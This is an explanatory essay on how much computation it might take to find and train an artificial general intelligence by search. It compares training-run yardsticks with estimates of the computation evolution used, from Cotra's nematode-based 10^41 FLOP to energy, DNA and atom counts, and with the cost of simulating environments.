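# Whether artificial general intelligence could be found by a small-scale search, and why estimates of its compute cost vary

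## What is being searched for, and how is the cost counted?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across almost all kinds of intellectual work. People have long disagreed about how much computation it would take to produce one. Some think it must take an enormous amount, since the only general intelligence we know of took hundreds of millions of years to evolve. Others think a clever search could find the right algorithm without a very large computer, and that the algorithm would run on modest hardware.

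One human brain performs roughly 10^24 (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) basic arithmetic operations while growing up. All the nervous systems in the history of animal life performed roughly 10^41. These two reference points differ by seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) because they count the computation used for different things.

### AGI and the transformative model

AGI has no agreed definition. A common one, used in TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’*, is a system that can beat people at any task involving thinking or reasoning and can adapt to new problems. Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, made his declaration in September 2026 about OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. TechRadar's writer suspected it was a sales pitch for Nvidia's chips. If Huang were right, the computation that went into Astra would be an upper limit on the amount needed, and the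 open question would be how much less would be enough.

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, is one of the most detailed estimates, but it has a different target. It estimates the computation needed to train a transformative AI (TAI), a single model capable enough to speed up world economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Cotra said she chose a tenfold speed-up because growth rose by about that factor with the industrial revolution, from 0.1% a year to 1%. A model counts as transformative if it would have this effect were its developers to sell it wherever it was profitable, so it would still count if a government kept it for military use.

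People often quote estimates for one of these targets as if they were estimates for the other. The two overlap, and Cotra described her target as something like "a classical AGI type system". But by 2022 she had come to think that great skill at software engineering might be enough to set off the change. A system could have that skill because it had memorised far more than any programmer, yet lack a person's ability to learn unfamiliar things quickly. Such a system would be transformative without being AGI. Conversely, an AGI that cost more per hour than the professionals it replaced might do little for growth. The error from confusing the two targets is probably modest next to seventeen orders of magnitude, but it matters when comparing estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred.

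### Amounts and rates

The amount of computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures the rate of computation rather than the amount. Older papers write the rate as FLOPS, which is often confused with the plural of FLOP.

A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^18 FLOP in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A machine a thousand times slower takes about twelve days to perform the same number. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, is a rate, so calculating a total also requires an assumption about how long the brain has to run.

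Counting cost in FLOP leaves out some of what training requires. Cotra's framework treats computation as the main bottleneck to AI progress. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that this lets one concrete quantity stand in for the much vaguer question of when transformative AI will arrive. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's report for lay readers, Karnofsky warned that training also takes researchers, experiments and a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task. Providing those tries could prove prohibitively difficult even for someone with all the chips in the world.

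### Finding a design, training it, running it

Human intelligence takes computation at three separate stages. Evolution produced the design of the brain, using about 10^41 FLOP if we count the work of all animal nervous systems. Cotra calls this figure the evolution anchor. Each brain then has to learn. Cotra allows about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, for a person to reach peak productivity, which at 10^15 FLOP/s comes to 10^24 FLOP, the lifetime anchor. Finally, an hour of adult thinking at the same rate takes 3,600 × 10^15, or 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

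Compute for AI can be counted at the same three stages. The first is the outer search, which looks for a learning algorithm or design, as evolution or a research programme does. The second is inner learning, which is what one candidate design does once it is fixed, as in a child's brain or a training run. The third is running the finished system. A low figure for one stage implies very little about the other two. For example, "the right algorithm would run on a laptop" describes only the third stage, and it could be true of an algorithm that needs a warehouse of chips for its training, or of one that trains overnight but takes a century to find.

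Published figures for real models usually cover only the training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* uses "training compute" to mean the final run. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less of it than the earlier GPT-4.5, but its development probably took more computation in total, including experiments. Those experiments are outer search in which people do the selecting. OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

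The boundary between search and learning also depends on the analogy one prefers. In the 2022 interview, Cotra compared the process that trains an AI to evolution, and compared human learning to what the finished system picks up while running. Her lifetime anchor instead compares the training run to a childhood. Both comparisons have some merit. A training run starts from random numbers, without the head start a baby inherits, but it works on one fixed design, as a child's brain does. Much of the disagreement over how much compute is needed comes from trusting different comparisons.

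### Two ways to search

Nearly all inner learning in today's large models works by gradient descent. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. The network takes in an example, such as a photograph, and outputs a guess. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the guess is. Calculus then gives the gradient, a list of slopes showing whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The computer moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss (new value = old value − step size × slope), then repeats the process with the next batch of examples. Because the direction of each step is calculated, training is more directed than the trial and error Karnofsky describes, in which the network tweaks its wiring after each example. Computing the gradient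 takes only about twice as much computation as producing the guess, even for a network with billions of parameters.

Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidates, scores them all, discards the worst and replaces them with altered copies of the best, some with random mutations and some combining parts of two parents. Then it repeats. Since it needs only a score, not slopes, it works where gradient descent cannot, for instance on computer programs, where there is no small step between one instruction and another. But each trial provides little information. Finding the slopes for a billion parameters by trial would require changing the parameters one at a time and running the network a billion times, whereas one gradient calculation gives them all. Noise also increases the number of trials needed, because a well-designed animal may die by accident, so a small advantage shows up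 only across many animals. Cotra mentions smaller populations and less noisy fitness signals as fairly straightforward ways to improve on natural selection.

### The sum

The cost of finding and training an AGI then comes to:

**total cost = number of candidates × evaluation cost + cost of the final training run**

A candidate is one design that the outer search tries, and its evaluation cost is the computation needed to find out how good it is.

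Suppose that a search goes through 10^6 candidates and that a full training run takes 10^24 FLOP. If each candidate must be fully trained to be judged, the search takes 10^6 × 10^24 = 10^30 FLOP, and the final run adds a negligible amount. If a test of 10^16 FLOP is enough to judge a candidate, the search takes 10^6 × 10^16 = 10^22 FLOP, and the final run makes up 99% of the total of 1.01 × 10^24 FLOP. The second total is about a million times smaller, even though the number of candidates and the resulting AGI are the same.

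In this example, the search and the final run use the same amount of compute when each test takes 10^18 FLOP, so making the tests smaller than that can at most halve the total. A test of 10^16 FLOP uses a hundred-millionth of the compute of a full run, and if it ranks the candidates wrongly, a poor design goes into the final run. If the results are merely noisy, repeating the test can help, but a hundred repeats bring the compute per candidate back up to 10^18 FLOP.

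Testing some abilities requires a lot of compute because they take a long time to show. Cotra calls this horizon length, meaning how much experience, in subjective time, it takes to tell whether one version of a model is better than another. By the naive calculation she gave in the interview, if useful feedback comes once an hour instead of once a second, and the model needs the same number of data points, training takes 3,600 times as much compute. The same applies to an outer search whose candidates must be tested on whether they can master a new skill over weeks.

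The formula also applies to evolution. The candidates were animals and the test was whether they left descendants, so almost all of the 10^41 FLOP belongs to the first term. The 10^24 FLOP that a single human brain uses while growing up is one part in 10^17 of that total.

### How small is small-scale?

A convenient unit is one modern data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI training) running for a year. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, in coarse 8-bit arithmetic. A year has 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the ceiling is about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Real training runs fall well short of the ceiling. Assume 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed, and assume that the chip achieves a third of its rated performance:

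2 × 10^15 × 1/2 × 1/3 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 10^22 FLOP

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). By a standard rule of thumb, training takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. The total is 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is thirty GPU-years.

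There are only outside estimates for the largest runs. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a public database of AI models, lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the New York Times put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 in October 2026. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) gives the same figures but cautions that they are estimates, because the big AI companies do not disclose the details of their training. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a similar estimate of 1.3 × 10^27 for a frontier model of 2026, "probably Mythos 5", a model from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

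The hardware makes this order of magnitude plausible. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying Astra was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At the H100 rate, 100,000 GPU-years come to 10^27 FLOP. Astra's chips are newer and faster, so the run could have taken well under a year.

| Yardstick | FLOP | H100 GPU-years | Basis |
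|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU for a year | 10^22 | 1 | arithmetic above |
| GPT-3, final run | 3 × 10^23 | 30 | arithmetic above |
| One human brain growing up | 10^24 | 100 | Cotra |
| Grok 4, final run | 5 × 10^26 | 50,000 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra, final run | nearly 10^27 | nearly 100,000 | New York Times, via Parekh |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10^19 | Cotra |

On this ladder, a small-scale search uses between about one GPU-year and the thirty GPU-years used to train GPT-3, including the final run. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, that is roughly $20,000 to $700,000. A determined hobbyist could afford the lower end, and a university group or a start-up could afford the upper end. In the worked example where tests use little compute, the search alone takes one GPU-year, but the final run brings the total to about a hundred, which is outside the range.

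The range includes models that were once at the frontier. Internazionale gives 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP for GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018. A single H100 would perform that much computation in about sixteen hours. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace somehow continued, a single training run would reach the evolution anchor about twenty years after Astra.

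## How much computation did evolution use?

The figure of 10^41 FLOP for evolution comes from multiplying three rough guesses: how many animals were alive at any moment, how much computation each one's nervous system did per second, and how long this went on. Other people have used different guesses, or started from the energy in sunlight or the copying of DNA, and their totals run from about 10^40 to 10^60. Some of that spread reflects uncertainty about biology, but most of it comes from different decisions about what to count.

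### From organisms to neurons

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked whether engineers could produce human-level AI by running evolution again on a computer. Such a search could leave out most of life. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry that supplies cells with energy, even though developing it may have been a large part of evolution's work. One could argue that the discoveries that matter for AI are in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old. The relevant population is then much smaller, since there are only about 10^19 insects alive today, compared with about 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar single cells.

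The number of animals gives only the number of candidates. To test each one's fitness, a simulation would plausibly have to let its brain develop, learn and act, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons.

They used insects as the basis because insects dominate the animal life on land by weight, with ants alone making up perhaps 15–20%. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, an ant 250,000 and a honeybee just under a million. Giving every insect a fruit fly's brain produces

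10^19 insects × 10^5 neurons = 10^24 neurons

This is deliberately high, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. Shulman and Bostrom then multiplied by ten to cover copepods (tiny crustaceans), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any one time. Humans add little to the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each, or under 10^18 neurons altogether.

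### The cost of simulating a neuron

The next number is the computation needed to simulate one neuron for one second, which depends almost entirely on how much detail the simulation includes. Shulman and Bostrom allowed 1,000 FLOP/s for an extremely simple model. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents through a neuron's membrane, needs 1.2 million FLOP/s. A multicompartmental model, which divides the neuron into many segments and tracks each one, needs a thousand to ten thousand times as much as Hodgkin-Huxley. A model that treats whole groups of neurons as a unit could need a hundred to a thousand times less computation than the extremely simple model.

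Finally, they supposed that the computer would replay a billion years of evolution in a single year, so it has to run 10^9 times faster than life did. For simple neurons, the required speed is

10^25 neurons × 10^3 FLOP/s × 10^9 = 10^37 FLOP/s

Over the 3.15 × 10^7 seconds in a year, that comes to about 3 × 10^44 FLOP. The total doesn't depend on choosing one year, because a computer that took ten years could run at a tenth of the speed. The same multiplication for the other models, with the largest reduction and the largest increase in computation that Shulman and Bostrom allowed, gives the following totals.

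| Neuron model | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year replay | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons as a unit | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Simple | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Multicompartmental | 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

The paper gives a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top matches the product of its stated inputs, but the bottom seems too low by a factor of a thousand. Those inputs yield 10^31 only if each neuron takes a thousandth of a FLOP/s, which is one operation every 17 minutes. The paper gives no reason for such a low figure.

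Correcting the slip strengthens the paper's conclusion that even a century of Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power per chip) would not close the gap. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times more powerful. A century at that pace would add fifteen orders of magnitude and bring the fastest machine to about 10^31 FLOP/s, almost exactly the printed low end. Reaching the corrected low end of 10^34 would take another twenty years.

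Shulman and Bostrom later describe their range as relating to the number of neural computations in our evolutionary past, but its figures are computing speeds rather than total amounts of computation. Anyone who takes 10^37 as the total for simple neurons underestimates that total by a factor of about 30 million.

### A world of worms

Cotra got 10^41 FLOP from a shorter calculation, multiplying time, population and computation per animal. She put the first nervous systems at about 600 million years ago, when animals split off from other complex life, and rounded this to 10^16 seconds. She used a nematode, a tiny worm, as the typical animal. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today run from 10^20 to 10^22, so she took 10^21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between neurons), and she assumed 10,000 FLOP/s per worm.

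10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Cotra used nematodes to represent the ancestors of humans on the grounds that small animals do a large share of all neural computation. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each total 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes' 10^25. But the human population was far smaller for most of our history, whereas the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. With 10^7 people, humans would do about a thousandth as much computation as the nematodes.

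The total is also the number of candidates multiplied by the computation used to evaluate each one. If a worm lives for about 10^6 seconds, or twelve days, then 10^31 worms have lived since nervous systems began, and each used 10^10 FLOP over its lifetime. An H100 could do the arithmetic for one lifetime in about ten microseconds. By this estimate, evolution used so much computation because it tested an enormous number of candidates, even though each test required very little.

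In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt object to treating the anchor as a guide to ability. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which by Cotra's figures is about as much computation as the world's nematodes perform in two seconds. If the anchor were a guide to ability, they argue, today's systems should be able to do only about as much as those nematodes do in a moment, which is plainly wrong. This is a good reason not to use the anchor to predict what a given amount of training will produce. It is a weaker objection to using the anchor to estimate how much computation the whole search used, because most of that computation went into testing many nematodes, with very little going into any one of them.

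Cotra did not claim much precision, writing that she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any of her others. She named two things the count leaves out: the cells that came before true neurons and the DNA of early animals. For an animal with very few neurons, simulating the DNA properly might take more computation than simulating the nervous system.

### Why the two counts differ by a factor of 3,000

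With a simple neuron model, Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give a total about 3,000 times larger than Cotra's, though neither work makes this comparison. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, each performing about 33 FLOP/s.

| | Shulman and Bostrom, simple neurons | Cotra | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons alive at once | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | about 30 |
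| FLOP/s per neuron | 1,000 | 33 | about 30 |
| Seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 | about 3 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 | about 3,000 |

The difference in time is the easiest to settle. A billion years is longer than nervous systems have existed, as Shulman and Bostrom say. Cotra's 6 × 10^8 years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounds down, and this rounding accounts for about half of the factor of three.

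The total number of neurons depends on how many a typical insect has. If it has 3,000, all insects together have 3 × 10^22, a tenth as many as the worms, and leaving them out barely changes Cotra's estimate. If it has 100,000, as a fruit fly does, all insects together have 10^24. At 33 FLOP/s per neuron, they would then add 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s to the worms' 10^25 and raise Cotra's total to 4 × 10^41 FLOP, an increase of less than one order of magnitude.

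The amount of computation per neuron is harder to settle. Shulman and Bostrom use the same figure for every neuron, however many synapses it has. Cotra's figure for the worm is a little over one FLOP/s per synapse, with only about 25 synapses per neuron. Her figure for a human brain is 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, or between one and ten FLOP/s per synapse, so her estimates per synapse are roughly consistent across very different animals. If the synapse is the right unit, 1,000 FLOP/s per neuron is too high for a worm and too low for a human. Since small animals make up most of the count, this favours a total closer to Cotra's.

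### What the sunlight allows

An estimate based on energy can serve as a check that doesn't require estimating the number of worms. Computation takes energy, and nearly all the energy available to life comes from the sun.

The physical minimum is known as the Landauer limit. Suppose that a memory cell could hold either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without keeping a record of what was there. The cell is now more orderly than before. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total amount of disorder to fall, so the surroundings have to become more disordered to compensate, and they do so by taking up heat. The least heat that erasing one bit can release is

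E = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. Ordinary computing erases bits all the time. When a machine adds two numbers and keeps only the sum, for example, it has lost information about what the two numbers were.

The forecaster Ege Erdil applied this limit to the whole planet, in a calculation that Ahuja and Schmidt set out. The Earth takes in and radiates away about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit costs at least 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the Earth's energy would pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

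- two to three orders of magnitude, because one FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures
- four to five, because real physical systems work well above the Landauer limit
- two to three, because most of the energy does nothing for evolution
- two, because the Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin and the cost of an erasure rises in proportion to temperature.

The deductions add up to between ten and thirteen orders of magnitude. Erdil deducts eleven, which gives 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Deducting ten would give a total of 10^46 FLOP, and deducting thirteen would give 10^43. Erdil's estimate is best read as a generous upper limit on neural computation, because it also includes energy used by plants, bacteria and muscles.

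Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower the upper bound by replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a real organism. They reasoned that a human turns energy into computation more efficiently than the average joule of sunlight does, since much sunlight is reflected back into space. Applying the human rate to all of Earth's energy should therefore still give an upper bound. One version divides the energy a person gets from food by the computation the brain does, and gives 2 × 10^40 FLOP. The other uses only the brain's energy and gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP. Both are below Cotra's 10^41, which Ahuja and Schmidt suggest replacing with 2 × 10^40.

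These figures are hard to reproduce from the method as described. A brain uses about 20 watts. At Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s it gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP from each joule. A billion years of the Earth's energy is 4 × 10^33 joules, so

4 × 10^33 joules × 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule = 2 × 10^47 FLOP

This is about three million times the published bound, and a different figure for the brain would not close the gap. A study of brain computation by Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s based on how neurons and synapses work, which changes the result by up to a factor of a hundred in either direction. Erdil reduces his estimate by two to three orders of magnitude to exclude energy that does nothing for evolution. The same reduction here leaves between 2 × 10^44 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP, which agrees well with his answer. The two should agree, because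 a brain uses about seven million times the Landauer minimum energy at 300 kelvin for each FLOP, and Erdil's first two deductions together allow for a factor of between one million and a hundred million.

The remaining roughly four orders of magnitude presumably come from further deductions in the accompanying spreadsheet, but the text does not explain them. Ahuja and Schmidt did the project over two months of a mentorship programme in 2023, at about ten hours a week, and posted it as a draft that might not be fully checked. Until someone sets out the missing steps, the bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 are weak grounds for revising Cotra's figure downwards. The energy supply is more than enough for the worms in Cotra's estimate, since 10^25 FLOP/s at the brain's efficiency needs 2 × 10^11 watts, about two millionths of the power the Earth absorbs.

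Shulman and Bostrom's total for simple neurons, 3 × 10^44 FLOP, is close to the ceiling from the energy calculation, and their totals for the two more detailed models, 10^47 and 10^51 FLOP, are far above it. The detailed models can exceed the ceiling because they include the computation a computer would need to reproduce the currents in a neuron, which the neuron produces physically without computing them. Their totals therefore estimate the compute needed for a very detailed simulation, and are much too high as estimates of the useful computation that animals did.

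### Counting DNA and atoms

All the figures so far leave out what goes on inside cells. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, collected estimates that include it, as part of an argument that computers are too slow to evolve complex programs from scratch. The most complete is by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. Earth has about 10^31 cells, mostly bacteria, each with about 10^6 base pairs (letters of the genetic code) of DNA, for a total of about 10^37 base pairs. A cell copies itself about once every 10^6 seconds, and 3 billion years is about 10^17 seconds, so each line of cells has had time to copy itself about 10^11 times.

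10^37 base pairs × 10^11 copyings = 10^48 copy operations

Mahoney raised this to about 10^50 to include the steps by which cells read their DNA and build proteins from it.

Another estimate quoted by Yampolskiy shows how uncertain that last step is. It puts the DNA on Earth at 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs and assumes that cells read all of it at once, at 30 bases per second, which comes to about 1.6 × 10^39 operations per second. Over 3 billion years, the total would be 10^56 operations, a million times more than Mahoney's estimate. But cells read only part of their DNA at any time. The estimate's own sources report that active *E. coli* bacteria read about a quarter of their genes, but nobody has a figure for the whole planet.

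DNA operations and FLOPs are also different units, so the ratio between the 10^48 and the 10^41 means little. Copying a letter of DNA is much simpler than multiplying two numbers, but simulating the chemistry a cell uses to copy it would take far more than one FLOP.

However, there is a serious argument for counting more than neurons. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a forum post, points out that when a child learns, the brain's own activity changes the brain, whereas evolution changes DNA. An animal's thoughts affect the DNA of later generations only through its survival and offspring, just as its heart and gut do. The post concludes that the count should not treat neural computation as special, and that a true upper bound would have to include the computation needed to simulate life down to the molecules.

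The post's calculation counts one operation per second for each atom. Multiplying 10^28 atoms per person by 10^10 people, a factor of 10^6 for other life and the environment, and 10^16 seconds gives 10^60 operations, but the post reports 10^70. Ahuja and Schmidt treat this as a typo, but the post also states that its result is about 10^30 times larger than Cotra's, which is true only of 10^70. The correct ratio is 10^19.

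Although the argument is right about how natural selection works, a search only has to do enough computation to tell a better candidate from a worse one. An engineer comparing two brain designs would have no reason to track every atom in the gut, just as a flight simulator doesn't have to model the atoms in the wing. A count of atoms gives an upper bound so high that it rules out almost nothing. According to the post itself, AI developers are unlikely ever to reach that bound.

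### Comparing the totals

These numbers often change as people repeat them. Yampolskiy quotes Shulman and Bostrom's full range, including the doubtful low end. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a widely read retrospective from February 2026, gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which it describes as the number of calculations in the brains of all animals. Cotra's figure for those calculations is 10^41, while 10^45 matches Erdil's estimate, which comes from the energy budget of the whole planet. The mistake makes the anchor ten thousand times too large, though it makes little difference to a forecast that gives the anchor a small weight.

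For neural computation alone, the most reasonable range seems to be 10^41 to 10^42 FLOP, with an upper limit of 10^45. The table lists the totals in ascending order. None of them subtracts the computation evolution wasted, includes all the computation needed to simulate an environment, or adjusts for the chance that Earth was unusually lucky.

| Estimate | What is counted | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
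| Ahuja and Schmidt, body | Earth's energy at the efficiency of a human body; steps not fully explained | 2 × 10^40 (upper bound) |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | Earth's energy at the efficiency of a human brain; steps not fully explained | 6 × 10^40 (upper bound) |
| Cotra | Nervous systems, with a nematode as the typical animal | 10^41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest model | 10^25 neurons, simulated in groups | 3 × 10^41 (recalculated) |
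| Shulman and Bostrom, simple model | 10^25 neurons at 1,000 FLOP/s each | 3 × 10^44 (recalculated) |
| Erdil, via Ahuja and Schmidt | Earth's energy, starting from the Landauer limit | 10^45 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, Hodgkin-Huxley model | 10^25 neurons with their electrical currents | 4 × 10^47 (recalculated) |
| Mahoney, via Yampolskiy | Copying of DNA in all cells | 10^48 (copy operations) |
| Mahoney, via Yampolskiy | The same, plus reading DNA and building proteins | 10^50 (operations in cells) |
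| Shulman and Bostrom, dearest model | 10^25 neurons, each in many segments | 4 × 10^51 (recalculated) |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 (corrected from 10^70) |

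## Would an engineered search cost more or less than evolution?

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP counts only the computation done by nervous systems. Engineers repeating evolution would also need compute to simulate the animals' environment, but they could skip much of what evolution wasted. The simulation would probably add little unless the environment had to be very detailed. The savings are probably much larger, but nobody has found a good way to measure them.

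### The cost of a world

Neurons respond to what an animal smells, touches and sees, so a simulation of evolution has to produce those signals. Sempere, in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that Cotra's total leaves out the compute this would take. A program that learns the board game Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network, and a simulated worm similarly needs simulated soil. Sempere doesn't estimate the missing compute, but gives two examples to show how widely it could vary. The video game Minecraft needs hardware that runs at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, while a £1.2 billion weather supercomputer that simulates only the atmosphere runs at 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

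Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied speeds like these by 10^16 seconds of evolution. They got 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft. For the atmosphere, they used a slower machine, at 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and got 4 × 10^29 FLOP, or four trillionths of Cotra's total. Even that is too high for a billion years of weather, because the machine simulates a day in about 25 minutes.

But neither example closely resembles the worms' world. One copy of Minecraft supports a few players, and a weather model divides the air into blocks far larger than a worm. Cotra's calculation has 10^21 worms alive at once, each in its own bit of soil, so the compute needed depends on how many animals need their own detailed surroundings.

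A commenter on Sempere's post worked out how much detail the estimate has room for. The worms' nervous systems perform 10^25 FLOP/s, so another 4 × 10^24 for the world would disappear in the rounding. Spread over the Earth's surface, that gives

4 × 10^24 FLOP/s ÷ 5 × 10^14 square metres ≈ 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre

A plot of 10 metres by 10 would get 10^12 FLOP/s, which the commenter thought was roughly the speed of a high-end graphics card. That is only 4,000 FLOP/s per worm. The commenter's estimate was 10,000 per worm, which would double the total. Either figure is far too little to run anything like a video game, although *C. elegans* has no eyes and may not need one.

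If simulating the world took 10^11 FLOP/s per worm, about what a modest graphics card provides, the total would be 10^32 FLOP/s, or 10^48 FLOP over the whole of evolution. That is seven orders of magnitude above Cotra's total. Sempere quotes Misha Yagudin, who would call a tenfold error a mistake and an error of 10^10 a disaster. On a logarithmic scale, this gap is closer to the disaster.

The commenter thought it more sensible to give graphics cards only to the human-sized animals. With ten billion of them, each could have about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic graphics, and the total would barely change. However, if the worms matter too little to need a simulated world, their neurons should also be left out of the count. If the ten billion larger animals have brains a hundredth as powerful as ours, at 10^13 FLOP/s each, their brains use 10^23 FLOP/s in total and the graphics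 cards use forty times as much. The total is still only about 4 × 10^40 FLOP, so the commenter's conclusion still holds.

Cotra herself expected that simulating the world would take no more computation than running the learner. She observed that programs that play video games use about as much computation as the games themselves, and that supplying text, images and video takes almost none. If the world and the learner need equal amounts, the total rises to 2 × 10^41. Another commenter pointed out that better learning algorithms may do little to reduce the computation needed to simulate physics, in which case the world would take up a growing share of the total over time.

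Animals and objects move from one plot to the next, so the machines simulating neighbouring plots would constantly have to wait for each other. This could add decades to the running time without adding much to the number of FLOP.

### Bodies, cells and simpler worlds

A brain also needs a body to act through. Lin (2022), in *A review of the Bio Anchors report*, would include at least the parts of the body that sense and move. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, Lin thinks simulating bodies and their surroundings could take a significant fraction of the total compute, but doubts that this would delay progress, given how good virtual reality already is.

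Simulating the inside of the body as well could take far more compute. The case for including it is that simple organisms solve hard problems without neurons, and that a faithful copy of evolution would have to grow each brain from its DNA. Counts of DNA operations start at about 10^48, and counting one operation per second for every atom gives 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt consider even the atomic figure much too low for a real molecular simulation, because atoms affect each other, so the work grows faster than the number of atoms. The forum post *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* makes the related point that a computer algorithm has to run inside a machine, whereas evolution is a physical process, so nature doesn't have to compute its physics.

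Engineers could avoid simulating an environment by giving the simulated brains robot bodies in the real world. Shulman and Bostrom dismiss this as prohibitively slow and expensive. Robots operate in real time, so they might take millions of years to repeat the important steps of evolution.

They also doubt that the world has to be lifelike. Natural selection favors fast reflexes and sharp eyesight, but designers could build a world that favors abstract reasoning and general problem-solving. Theorem-proving programs already work in purely symbolic worlds. A well-chosen test of a candidate might also take far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a lifetime.

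There is some evidence for this view. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned Go by imitating experts and then improved by playing against itself, and its successor learned from self-play alone. A Go board takes almost no compute to simulate, but the program learned only Go. Language models are a better example, because they learned a wide range of skills from text. However, people wrote that text, and it contains a great deal that a search starting from worms would have to discover for itself. Text also doesn't react when a learner tries something new. The case for worlds that take little compute to simulate is therefore good for engineers who can use human data, and weaker for a search that starts from nothing.

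| What the simulation adds | Extra FLOP | Total, including Cotra's 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft | 5 × 10^27 | 10^41 |
| A model of the atmosphere | 4 × 10^29 | 10^41 |
| A world that costs as much as the nervous systems | 10^41 | 2 × 10^41 |
| A graphics card for each worm | 10^48 | 10^48 |
| Every atom, at one operation per second | 10^60 | 10^60 |

### What evolution wasted

Evolution selected for many things besides intelligence, so an engineered search could need less compute. Shulman and Bostrom note that a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. In a dangerous environment, animals die before they can benefit from learning. A lot of selection also went into contests unrelated to thinking, such as the one between parasites and immune systems. If one in a thousand of the deaths that steered evolution had to do with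 brains, a search that selected only for intelligence could reduce the compute needed by up to three orders of magnitude. That fraction is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real one.

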